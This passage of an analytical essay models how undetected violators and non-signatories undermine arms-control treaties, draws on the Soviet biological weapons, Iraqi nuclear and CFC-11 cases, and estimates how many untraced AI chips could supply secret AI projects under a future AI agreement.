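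A penalty that deters countries from staying out of a treaty will also deter cheating only if the other parties see the violation. Barrett's essay claims that such a treaty deters cheating "free-of-charge", because the worst a cheat can plausibly do is behave like a non-member, so a penalty large enough to prevent that will also prevent smaller violations. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, holds up as a success a case in which the other parties usually could see violations, since no government can hide a tariff from the exporters who face it. The United States put tariffs on imported steel in 2002, the World Trade Organization ruled against them, and President Bush lifted them shortly before European tariffs were due to hit Florida's citrus fruit and other American goods.

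### A treaty with hidden players

A simple model, with numbers chosen only for illustration, shows how hidden players change the value of restraint. Suppose that several governments have agreed to hold back. The number of hidden players follows a Poisson distribution with mean m, and each of them independently has a probability w of succeeding at what the treaty forbids. On average m·w of them succeed, and the chance that none does is e^(−m·w). Restraint pays each government 10 if no hidden player succeeds and 0 if at least one does. If the governments drop the treaty and race openly, each gets 4. Restraint is worth it as long as

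10 · e^(−m·w) > 4,

which means that m·w must be below ln 2.5, or about 0.92. If each hidden player has a one-in-four chance of success, the treaty is worth keeping with up to 3.7 of them on average. If racing pays 9 instead of 4, the limit on m·w falls to about 0.11, and an average of one hidden player in two is already too many. Governments that agree about the hidden players may therefore still disagree about the treaty, because they disagree about how bad an open race would be.

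The limit depends heavily on the assumption that hidden players do not affect the payoff from racing. Suppose instead that a hidden player's success also ruins the outcome for governments that race, but that racing cuts each hidden player's chance of success from 0.25 to 0.10. Only the difference of 0.15 then counts against the treaty, and the limit rises from 3.7 hidden players to 6.1. If racing did not reduce hidden players' chance of success, they would be no reason to abandon the treaty, however many there were.

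The value of restraint also depends on how the number of hidden players is distributed, even when the average is the same. Suppose there is a 90% chance of no hidden players and a 10% chance of 20, as might happen if designs leak. The average is two. If each hidden player has a one-in-four chance of success, restraint is worth 9.0, compared with 6.1 under a Poisson distribution with the same average.

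### How closely the parties must watch each other

Each government could also break the treaty in secret. Suppose that a breakout pays 12 if nobody detects it in time and 2 if somebody does, and let d be the detection probability. Cheating is then worth 12 − 10d on average, so a government complies only if

d ≥ 1.2 − e^(−m·w).

With no hidden players, a 20% chance of detection is enough. When m·w is 0.5, complying is worth only 6.1 and the chance of detection must be about 59%, so the parties have to watch each other more closely because of players who never signed.

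This calculation holds the breakout payoffs fixed at 12 and 2, which assumes that a government that breaks out is safe from hidden players. That could be true if it won a decisive lead before any of them succeeded. If a hidden player's success would harm everyone equally, it would reduce the breakout payoffs as much as the payoff from complying. The table compares these two cases with a third, in which breaking out halves the expected number of successful hidden players.

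| m·w | Value of restraint | Detection needed if breaking out removes the risk | If it halves the risk | If it leaves the risk unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 9.0 | 30% | 25% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 7.8 | 42% | 32% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 59% | 42% | 20% |
| 0.92 | 4.0 | 80% | 57% | 20% |

In the last column, hidden players make the treaty less valuable without making cheating more tempting. So it matters a great deal whether governments believe getting ahead would protect them.

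All these figures also assume that a detected breakout is punished. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank critical of arms control, argues that the US government is typically reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If the parties punish only half of the violations they detect, the necessary detection probability doubles, to 40% with no hidden players. With m·w at 0.5 and fixed breakout payoffs, it would exceed 100%, so no amount of monitoring would be enough.

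### Why states refuse inspections

States rarely accept more monitoring, even when it could make a treaty hold. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think this is mainly because monitoring that assures a state of its rival's compliance may also help it attack that rival. Inspectors who check a military base for banned missiles also learn how well it is defended.

In their model, one state may arm and another monitors it. Let λ be the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that the monitor notices arming that has not yet succeeded. Let S be what the two states together gain from a deal, G what the arming state gains if it succeeds, k the cost of trying, and δ the weight on the next period. The arming state can be trusted to comply if

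δ · [λ + τ(1 − λ)] · S ≥ δ · λ · G − k.

The left side is the largest reward the monitor can offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that the arming is detected and the reward stops. The right side is the expected gain from arming, minus its cost. If the monitor's own spies and satellites make τ high enough, the states can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise the arming state has to let inspectors in, and it will do so only if what they learn would not make an attack or a new arms race worthwhile for the other side. No deal is possible when the monitor needs more openness than the arming state can safely allow.

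If inspections revealed only whether a state was arming, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. Perfect monitoring would leave both states in the same military position as they would be in without a deal, but save them the cost of arming. This result holds only for two players. In the worked treaty, once m·w passes 0.92, even perfect inspections of every party would not make restraint worthwhile.

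Hidden players also worsen the conflict between openness and safety. Suppose the access needed for a detection probability of d lets the inspecting government earn 4 + 5d by exploiting what it learns. With no hidden players, full access is safe, because exploiting it yields 9 and keeping the treaty yields 10. When m·w is 0.5, keeping the treaty yields only 6.1, so any detection probability above about 41% would tempt the inspector to exploit its access, but compliance requires 59%. With these payoffs, no treaty is possible once m·w passes about 0.41, less than half the limit when inspections were harmless.

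### The evidence from past negotiations

Coe and Vaynman test their argument on three arms races, starting with the conflict over Iraq's weapons between 1990 and 2003. Iraq had suspended its banned programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them after sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors. Most of the blocked visits were to Saddam Hussein's palaces or to the security office that both hid the weapons programmes and guarded him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting plots against the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide.

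Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so spies could count them. A factory that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, and only inspectors could have checked whether it had. Britain refused inspections because they would have shown how poorly armed it was, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

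During the Cold War, a proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks succeeded after satellites made missile silos easy to count. The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned land-based intermediate-range missiles, needed inspections because the missiles were mobile. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them at its own sites. The two sides settled on narrower access, including a sensor at a missile factory that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of other missiles.

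These cases are good evidence that fear of exposure blocked some agreements, but we can learn less from them about how often this happens. Coe and Vaynman point out that the three arms races account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, though that figure measures the size of the races, not the share of failures their theory explains.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, test this more broadly, on 24 military technologies. They ask how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. If the uses look alike, monitors need more access, and if the technology is widely used, that access reveals more secrets. Agreements failed to emerge for almost every technology with both problems, including drones and cyber weapons. Nuclear technology has only the first problem, and states have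 accepted intrusive inspections of it. Vaynman and Volpe set the categories and judged the cases themselves, so a test by other researchers would be stronger evidence.

Trachtenberg argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025) that meaningful agreements are impossible because China and Russia want to overturn the stability that the United States wants to preserve. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (2024), Weisiger places the question of whether adversaries will negotiate at all before that of enforcement. Maurer, in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), includes military advantage among the reasons states seek agreements.

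Coe and Vaynman reply that even a state determined to gain superiority should prefer to get it as cheaply as possible, and that enough monitoring makes a rival's intentions irrelevant. This holds in their model, where a deal only has to save both sides money. The argument is weaker if one side expects an arms race to ruin the other, because that side then wants the race to be expensive.

The INF Treaty has more than one possible explanation, because both the inspection plan and the Soviet leadership changed between the failed talks and the successful ones. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues that political upheaval makes monitored agreements more likely, because a state that was sure its rival would cheat becomes less sure and will risk an agreement if it can monitor the rival closely. Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them slightly more common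 than wars between states.

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 treaties and found that nearly 40% have no oversight. States signed 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Spies and satellites may be enough to monitor compliance with some of the treaties that lack oversight. Another possible explanation, which Barrett mentions, is that countries often promise only what they would have done anyway.

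### False alarms

Monitoring can also produce false alarms, where something innocent looks like a violation. Coe and Vaynman assume in their model that evidence of arming appears only when a state has armed, but they note that false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a false alarm each year, and that a false alarm ends the treaty. The treaty then has a 40% chance of ending within ten years, even if everyone keeps it.

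False alarms also weaken the incentive to comply, because a government that complies may still be punished. In the worked treaty without hidden players, suppose a compliant government has a 10% chance of being wrongly accused and then gets 2, the same payoff as a cheat who is caught. Complying is now worth 9.2 instead of 10, and the detection probability needed to deter cheating rises from 20% to 28%.

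O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, criticises rating a monitoring system by its detection probability alone. A government could detect every violation by always accusing its partner, but the treaty would collapse. O'Neill instead describes a system by a curve that shows the chance of accusing a guilty state and the chance of accusing an innocent one at each standard of proof. Both chances rise when a government demands less evidence.

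How much a suspicious signal proves also depends on what the government believed beforehand. By Bayes' rule,

odds of a violation after the signal = odds before × P(signal if guilty) / P(signal if innocent).

O'Neill shows that better monitoring can leave a government less certain whether a signal of guilt reflects a real violation. In one example, the original system signals guilt in 30% of violations and 20% of innocent cases, and the improved system does so in 76% and 10%. The inspected state knows which system it faces, and cheats with a probability of 53% under the original and 12% under the improved one. A signal of guilt means a 63% chance of a violation under the original system, but only a 50% chance under the improved one, because the improved system prevents most of the cheating and so a larger share of its alarms are false.

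The example undermines the common demand among American officials in the 1980s that verification should leave as little ambiguity as possible. It also means that a government with an excellent verification system should hesitate before acting on an alarm. How much doubt to tolerate is partly a political choice. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how, in early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to support a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but no measurement showed that either number was right. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

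Better technology may at least reduce the need for inspections. Game theorists study this with inspection games, which *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines as models of an inspector checking someone who may gain by breaking a rule. *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection* (Wittman, 1989) found that, paradoxically, states use verification technology less often when it is better. The worked treaty shows the same pattern. Without hidden players, deterrence requires an overall detection probability of 20%. If an inspection catches 40% of violations, the parties must inspect half the time, but if it catches 80%, they need to inspect only a quarter of the time. Fewer inspections mean fewer chances for a false alarm and fewer secrets exposed. But with m·w at 0.5 and fixed breakout payoffs, the parties must carry out even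 the better inspection about three-quarters of the time.

Hidden players are another source of false alarms. If there are two on average, and each has a 10% chance of leaving a trace in a given year, such as a missing shipment of chips, the parties have an 18% chance of finding at least one trace that year. A government might believe there is a 10% chance that its partner is cheating and a 50% chance that cheating would leave a trace. A trace would prove the partner's guilt if there were no hidden players, but with two expected, it raises the probability of guilt only to 27%. A government that had ruled out hidden players would end the treaty over a trace that somebody else probably left.

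One remedy is to respond to an alarm with a second check instead of an accusation. O'Neill suggests that when a seismic network detects a possible nuclear test, inspectors could drill at the site and look for radioactivity, which would bring the false alarm rate close to zero. In a related example, a system of this kind lowers the chance of a false accusation by 13.5 percentage points and the chance of catching a violation by only about 0.5 points. Cheating becomes slightly more common because the inspecting state accuses less readily, but both sides prefer the new system.

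A second check is easy when the first signal comes with a location, as an earthquake does, but missing chips could be anywhere. To clear itself, the accused government would have to show that it had none of them anywhere on its territory, which could mean opening far more of that territory to inspectors than the original suspicion seemed to justify. It may refuse for the same reason Iraq did, and its partner may draw the same wrong conclusion.

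## What happened when past treaties had hidden violators?

The Soviet Union, Iraq and several Chinese companies each secretly broke treaty rules for years before anybody could prove it. No other party left any of the three treaties over the violations, but the parties agreed on much stronger inspections in only one case, after Iraq's violations.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which was signed in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, bans states from developing, producing or keeping biological weapons. A British draft had provided for on-site inspections, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed them when they negotiated the final text, according to Milton Leitenberg's testimony to the US House of Representatives, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). The parties could then check on each other only by ordinary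 spying.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 while planning to break it. A few months earlier, at the end of 1971, its leadership had approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as civilian.

The first strong clue came by accident in April 1979, when anthrax killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, reports that President Boris Yeltsin eventually confirmed the leak. Outside investigators could not visit the city to settle the matter until 1992.

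Better evidence came from people who had worked in the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described what it did. On 15 May 1990 the American and British governments confronted Moscow. According to a 2013 presentation from the University of Maryland's CISSM, when Colonel Kanatjan Alibekov delivered the written denial to Victor Karpov, the deputy foreign minister, Karpov told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true." Alibekov later moved to the United States, took the name Ken Alibek and published his own account.

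Yeltsin told Western leaders about the programme in January 1992, according to the American research group FAS. Later that year a deputy foreign minister, Grigory Berdennikov, publicly admitted that banned activities had continued from 1946 until March 1992, The Independent reported in *Russia broke germ weapons ban*. The Soviet Union and then Russia had broken the treaty for 17 years, 13 of them after the outbreak in Sverdlovsk.

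Even this admission did not settle whether the work had stopped. Yeltsin ordered an end to it in April 1992, but historians quoted in Wikipedia's *Soviet biological weapons program* conclude that his order did not end it. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's sites, but the visits never included the Russian military laboratories and ended within a few years.

The parties then tried to add inspections to the treaty by negotiating a verification protocol, starting in 1995. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that the inspections would not catch a determined cheat and would expose secrets about biodefence and commercial research. The negotiations collapsed, and the convention still has no formal verification regime.

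The Biological Weapons Convention survived, but probably not because its members had found a way to deter cheating. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, and did not return to them when it learned about the Soviet programme. It already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. If a state prefers to go without a weapon whatever its rival does, discovering that the rival has cheated gives it no reason to leave the treaty.

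### Iraq's undeclared nuclear work

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. Under this treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and allow the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check their nuclear material. In practice, the IAEA checked what Iraq declared and did not look for undeclared material.

In June 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, scientists from the Iraqi programme said the attack pushed Iraq away from openly acquiring the means to make plutonium and towards enriching uranium at secret sites. The secret work continued for about ten years, some of it at the Tuwaitha research centre, where IAEA inspectors regularly checked the declared material.

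Iraq also planned to misuse material that the IAEA was checking. In November 1990, inspectors made a routine check of the highly enriched uranium that Iraq held as fuel for research reactors. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, Iraqi officials later admitted that they had planned to divert all of it after that inspection. The plan called for the final work on a weapon to be done by April 1991.

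Iraq exposed its secret nuclear programme by invading Kuwait. After a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in early 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare its nuclear activities and open any site inspectors wanted to see. In April Iraq declared only the material the IAEA already knew about.

The inspectors now had far more power than before, but they still had to know where to look. The press had speculated about secret work for years, but according to the IAEA, nobody had hard information, and the little information available came from national governments. Iraqi crews buried the equipment for one enrichment method, dug it up again and moved it between sites by convoy. According to FAS, the second inspection team located this equipment at military camps, where guards refused to let the inspectors in. The inspectors photographed a convoy trying to leave by a back entrance, and Iraqi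 personnel fired warning shots. In July 1991 Iraq admitted that it had enriched uranium by three methods.

This discovery led the IAEA to introduce the Additional Protocol in May 1997. Under it, states give the agency more information and wider access, and more than 140 states have since brought one into force. In *Experiences in Iraq, South Africa and DPRK*, a video history from the American government laboratory PNNL, one speaker recalls the lesson of Iraq that no reforms made sense unless they gave strong assurance that states were not doing undeclared work, even at sites the IAEA already knew about.

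However, the German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung points out that the protocol is voluntary. The states that worry others most can refuse to sign it or stop applying it, as Iran did in 2021. The Non-Proliferation Treaty itself survived. Its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, although they knew by then how badly the old inspections had failed.

Iraq's record of deception also meant that its denials carried little weight before the American invasion in 2003. Investigators who searched the country afterwards found no evidence that it had restarted its nuclear programme, according to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear security.

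### A banned gas in the atmosphere

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. It lasts for decades in the atmosphere and carries chlorine to the ozone layer, where the chlorine destroys ozone. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every country has ratified, phased out production by 2010. Governments report their own production, and from 2006 the total they reported was close to zero.

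Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), who measure the air for research, reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the concentration of CFC-11 had fallen about half as fast since 2012 as in the previous decade.

Scientists could roughly infer emissions of CFC-11 from how fast the amount in the atmosphere was falling. In the mid-2010s the atmosphere held about 5.3 million tonnes. CFC-11 lasts 57.5 years on average, so about 92,000 tonnes should have broken down each year. But the total was shrinking by only about 0.4%, or 21,000 tonnes, a year, so new emissions must have been roughly 70,000 tonnes a year. Montzka and colleagues used a more detailed model and estimated emissions of 67,000 tonnes a year for 2014 to 2016, which is 13,000 more than the average for 2002 to 2012.

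This inference assumes that the gas was breaking down at its usual rate. Slower breakdown or a change in the winds could produce similar measurements without any new emissions. Montzka and colleagues estimated that changes in the winds might account for up to half of the apparent increase. The difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had also grown by 50%, which suggested a new source in the north. At an observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 levels began to rise and fall with those of other industrial gases from eastern Asia, which they had not done before 2013. Leaks from old foam could not plausibly have grown fast enough to explain the change, so unreported production was the most likely cause.

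The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, then bought chemicals online from Chinese suppliers, tested them and found CFC-11. Foam makers had probably gone back to the banned gas to save money, according to Yang (2024) in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*. Stricter building standards and the phase-out of a replacement gas had raised the replacement's price. The EIA estimated that China had emitted between 10,307 and 12,165 tonnes of CFC-11 a year from 2012 to 2017.

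The Chinese delegation at first condemned the EIA's report as "baseless accusations" against a party to the treaty. Four months later, after a nationwide inspection campaign, it admitted that China's system for monitoring these gases was extremely weak.

In 2019 Matthew Rigby and other scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to estimate that eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year than before 2013, which was at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. The extra emissions came mainly from Shandong and Hebei provinces, according to NOAA (2021), the American agency that runs one of the monitoring networks.

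By mid-2019 Chinese officials had shut down three hidden plants, one of them behind a seafood workshop. China's own account, in UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), lists about 43 tonnes of CFC-11 found at these plants, and fines of 1.4 million yuan (about $200,000) for six companies that had used it. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, estimate that unreported production worldwide was 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2018. The 43 tonnes found is less than 0.2% of even the lowest estimate for one year.

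Emissions nevertheless fell by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes a year, close to the level before the increase. This was most likely because other producers stopped for fear of getting caught. Park and colleagues (2021) found in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* that emissions from eastern China had also returned to their earlier level. If the decline lasts, the extra chlorine should stay below 2.5% of the total chlorine in the atmosphere from other gases, although foam that contains the illegal gas will keep leaking for years.

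The treaty survived this violation too. Yang notes that China avoided formal attribution or penalty. Japan warned that it might be difficult to keep funding developing countries if one of them was still producing the gas, but the fund continued.

The parties have done much less to strengthen the treaty itself. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXI/3* (2019), they asked scientists to find the gaps in global air monitoring. Six years later, in *Decision XXXVII/1*, they set aside $100,000 to keep evaluating possible sites for new stations. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they agreed on $695 million for the fund at their November 2026 meeting but could not agree on how to set up the stations. Most of the improvement in enforcement therefore came from the country where inspectors had found the illegal plants.

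### Why the reactions differed

Part of the difference is how much each government had to gain from cheating. China's government gained little from illegal foam and risked its reputation by protecting the companies that made it, so it turned against the violators once they were exposed. The illegal plants seem to have been hiding from their own government too, which would make them hidden players. The Soviet and Iraqi governments were hidden defectors. They were the violators themselves, and they badly wanted the weapons.

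States accepted stronger nuclear inspections after Iraq but could not agree on biological ones, which fits Vaynman and Volpe's findings on technologies with both military and civilian uses. Vaccine research can closely resemble weapons research, and far more companies and laboratories have secrets to protect in biology than in nuclear work. Power also mattered. Iraq had just lost a war and had to let inspectors in, whereas nobody could force Russia to open its military laboratories or the United States to accept the draft protocol.

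The faster a violation does harm, the better the monitoring has to be. Suppose that the other parties have the same chance of discovering a violation each year, and that deterring it requires a 20% chance of discovery before the harm is done. An annual chance of 3.7% is enough if the harm takes six years, but 20% is needed if it takes one. The ozone layer could withstand five or six years of illegal production without lasting damage. Iraq's plan for its declared uranium would have left the other parties only a few months to discover the violation.

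A signal that crosses borders also makes it easier for outsiders to detect a violation and later check whether it is being corrected. Scientists in Hawaii could measure CFC-11 without China's permission, whereas outsiders needed an accident or a defector to learn about the Soviet laboratories. The same measurements later confirmed that emissions had fallen, so other countries did not have to trust Chinese inspectors, and China could show that the problem was shrinking without opening every factory. Neither Russia in the 1990s nor Iraq in 2003 had a comparable way to clear itself. But identifying the culprits from the signal was slow. A year passed between the first published finding and the estimate for eastern China, and part of the increase still has no known source.

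Three cases are too few to show which of these features matters most. CFC-11 had low military value, slow effects and a signal that spread, and any one of these might explain why that case went relatively well.

Discovering a violation can lead other parties to leave a treaty, as happened with the INF Treaty, the 1987 missile ban. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, failed to get Russia to comply, and left the treaty in 2019. American officials also wanted such missiles to counter China, which had never joined. Because of China, going without the missiles had become a bigger disadvantage for the United States, so it had less reason to tolerate Russia's violation. In the Soviet biological case, by contrast, the United States had no use for the weapons it had given up.

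### The violations nobody found

Historians can study only the violations that were discovered, and these may differ from the rest. Suppose that half of all violations have a 20% chance of discovery each year and the other half have a 1% chance. Each violation ends when the other parties discover it, or after 20 years if they never do. They would discover 99% of the first kind but only 18% of the second, so about four in ten violations would never appear in the record. Discovered violations would have lasted 5.6 years on average, compared with 11.6 years for all violations.

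The size of the error depends on these invented numbers, but its direction is clear as long as some violations are harder to find than others. The known cases make violations look shorter and easier to detect than they are. They also cannot show how often states cheat, because nobody knows how many violations went undetected.

Even the discovered violations are only partly known. Most of what outsiders know about the Soviet programme comes from people who worked for Biopreparat. These workers lacked the clearances to know about decisions at the top, according to a paper from the US National Defense University. Zilinskas, who studied the programme, writes that the defence ministry's part was larger and more important than Biopreparat's and remains unknown to outsiders.

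South Africa built seven nuclear explosive devices in the 1980s and had secretly dismantled them by 1991. Kelley (2023), who took part in the IAEA's inspections, describes how the government told the world in 1993 and invited the agency to check its account. South Africa had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty when it built the devices, so it was a hidden player rather than a hidden defector. Other governments suspected that it had a weapons programme, but without the confession they might still not know whether it had ever finished a bomb.

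Atmospheric measurements show more HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that the Montreal Protocol also controls, than countries' reports can explain. Illegal releases could account for the gap, but so could faulty equipment or poor estimates. The cause remains unresolved, and in November 2026 the parties asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily.

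## How many AI developers could be working undetected?

Nobody can count undetected AI developers, but the number of AI chips limits how many there could be. On one rough estimate, about a million powerful chips are unaccounted for. They could supply at most ten secret projects of 100,000 chips each, or a hundred of 10,000. The relevant figure depends on how many chips it takes to build the AI that an agreement restricts.

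### How many chips make a player

In an agreement on AI, a player is any organisation able to build AI at the restricted level. Proposals usually define that level by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the limits in four proposals. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, another proposal sets the limit at 10^25, and the other two set it at 10^27.

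Suppose an H100, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, about 40% of its maximum. The table shows how many H100s a project would need to finish a training run in a year, and how many such projects a million H100s could supply.

| Operations in the training run | H100s needed | Most projects possible |
|---|---|---|
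| 10^24 | 80 | 12,500 |
| 10^25 | 800 | 1,250 |
| 10^26 | 8,000 | 125 |
| 10^27 | 80,000 | 12 |

A project that could wait two years would need half as many chips. Scher and colleagues would also ban anyone from using more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further. Eight H100s could perform that many operations in a year, and so many companies and universities own eight chips that counting chips would tell us almost nothing about the number of players at that level.

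The row for 10^26 is probably the most relevant to current AI. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A limit of 10^27 would not have covered these models, some of which advanced the frontier. By the arithmetic above, 8,000 H100s could train such a model in a year.

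That would be true only for a project that already knew what Anthropic knows. Experiments before the final training run also use a lot of computing power, which Kaplan calls "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A secret project that had to make its own discoveries would need many more chips than the table suggests.

### Chips without a known owner

The estimate of a million unaccounted-for chips comes from Koopmanschap and Barten, who start from data by the research group Epoch AI. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. It located facilities holding about 15% of the total. These figures are probably in H100-equivalents (the computing power of one H100) rather than individual chips, because Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives 660,000 H100-equivalents as about 3% of the world's stock, which implies a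 similar total of about 22 million.

A chip can be untraced without being hidden. Epoch AI assigns chips to owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports, so it may not trace a chip if nobody wrote publicly about the sale. Of the 4.5 million untraced chips, about 1.1 million are attributable to China as a whole. The other 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving "on the order of a million" untraced. That figure is a judgement, and they also write that the chips with no known owner could number anywhere from hundreds of thousands to millions.

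The 15% figure is low for a similar reason. Epoch looked only for large facilities that it could confirm from public sources, and most of the chips it did not locate belong to well-known companies. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle controlled 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The American government could ask those five companies where their chips are.

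A chip can be hidden even when its buyer is known, because sales records show who bought it but not where it went. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to press reports that Epoch cites. When Nvidia catalogued the company's sites, it found about 86,000. That leaves about 50,000 chips that had a known owner but weren't found at its sites.

Even a perfect register of chip owners would miss some developers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. A secret project could rent computing power from a cloud company under a false description of its work, and every chip would still be accounted for.

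### What smuggling shows about the uncertainty

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have supplied them anyway. Epoch estimates with 90% confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, which is roughly a third of China's AI computing power and about as much as xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time.

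Epoch made two estimates and averaged them. The first started with indictments and press reports, which describe almost 300,000 H100-equivalents leaving legitimate supply chains. Epoch lowered this total to account for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, giving a median of about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. This method gave a median of about 700,000.

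Most of the uncertainty in the first estimate comes from one number, the share of smuggling that becomes public. If 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, and those cases are 80% of all smuggling, the total is about 190,000. If they are only 10%, the total is 1.5 million. Epoch's central guess is 25%, based partly on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be easier or harder to hide than chip smuggling.

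Two earlier estimates are only weak evidence for Epoch's estimate. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk started from that estimate and arrived at a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch also borrowed part of its dealer model from the think tank. If the think tank's assumptions about dealers are wrong, all three estimates are likely to be wrong in the same direction.

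Smuggled chips are also a poor guide to the number of hidden developers. Selling them is legal inside China, and many of the buyers may be ordinary companies that do AI work openly. Dealers described orders of 200 or 300 chips, and one of 2,000, all far too small for a frontier project. Of the 12 diversion cases Epoch lists, only two involve more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, and only one other reaches about 10,000.

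But those two cases make up almost 90% of the computing power on the list. In the larger one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. The indictment states explicitly only that $510 million worth reached China. If the allegations are true, this scheme alone could have supplied a project of 100,000 H100-equivalents.

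### What a government could hide on purpose

A government that planned to break an agreement could start collecting chips before it signed. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considered this possibility in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from July 2026 in which the United States and China jointly control AI chips. Alexander (2026) reports in *Introducing Plan A* that the group estimates the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Most of these are in data centres too big to hide, and chip companies' customer records would lead to the rest. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, similarly estimate that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare.

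These figures are far above the 15% that Epoch located, mainly because governments could make companies open their records. But no government has attempted such a search, so the 98.5% figure is a forecast.

The group also made a more specific estimate of how much China could hide, assuming that China begins a well-run diversion effort a year before the deal and that the United States competently carries out the group's recommended policies. China could then hold between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power when the deal starts without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The group sees an 80% chance that the true figure lies in this range. Alexander treats 1.5% of chips as unlocated, which is a cautious figure because it is close to the top of the range.

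The number of chips these percentages represent depends on when the deal starts. They come to between 20,000 and 280,000 of the 20.2 million that Epoch counted. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and the same percentages would then be 200,000 to 2.8 million. China could then supply at most 28 projects of 100,000 chips each, up from two. A later deal would therefore leave room for more hidden projects even if the parties were just as good at finding chips.

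Members of the AI Futures Project had different intuitions about secret projects while they were writing. The group remains substantially uncertain and thinks further work could greatly improve the analysis. The estimate also depends on China having only one year to prepare, and a government that began earlier could presumably hide more.

The estimate also treats China as a hidden defector but leaves out hidden players, such as a company or a third country. Alexander thinks no other country could do much with AI, which is more plausible if a project needs 100,000 chips than if it needs 1,000.

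### As the requirements fall

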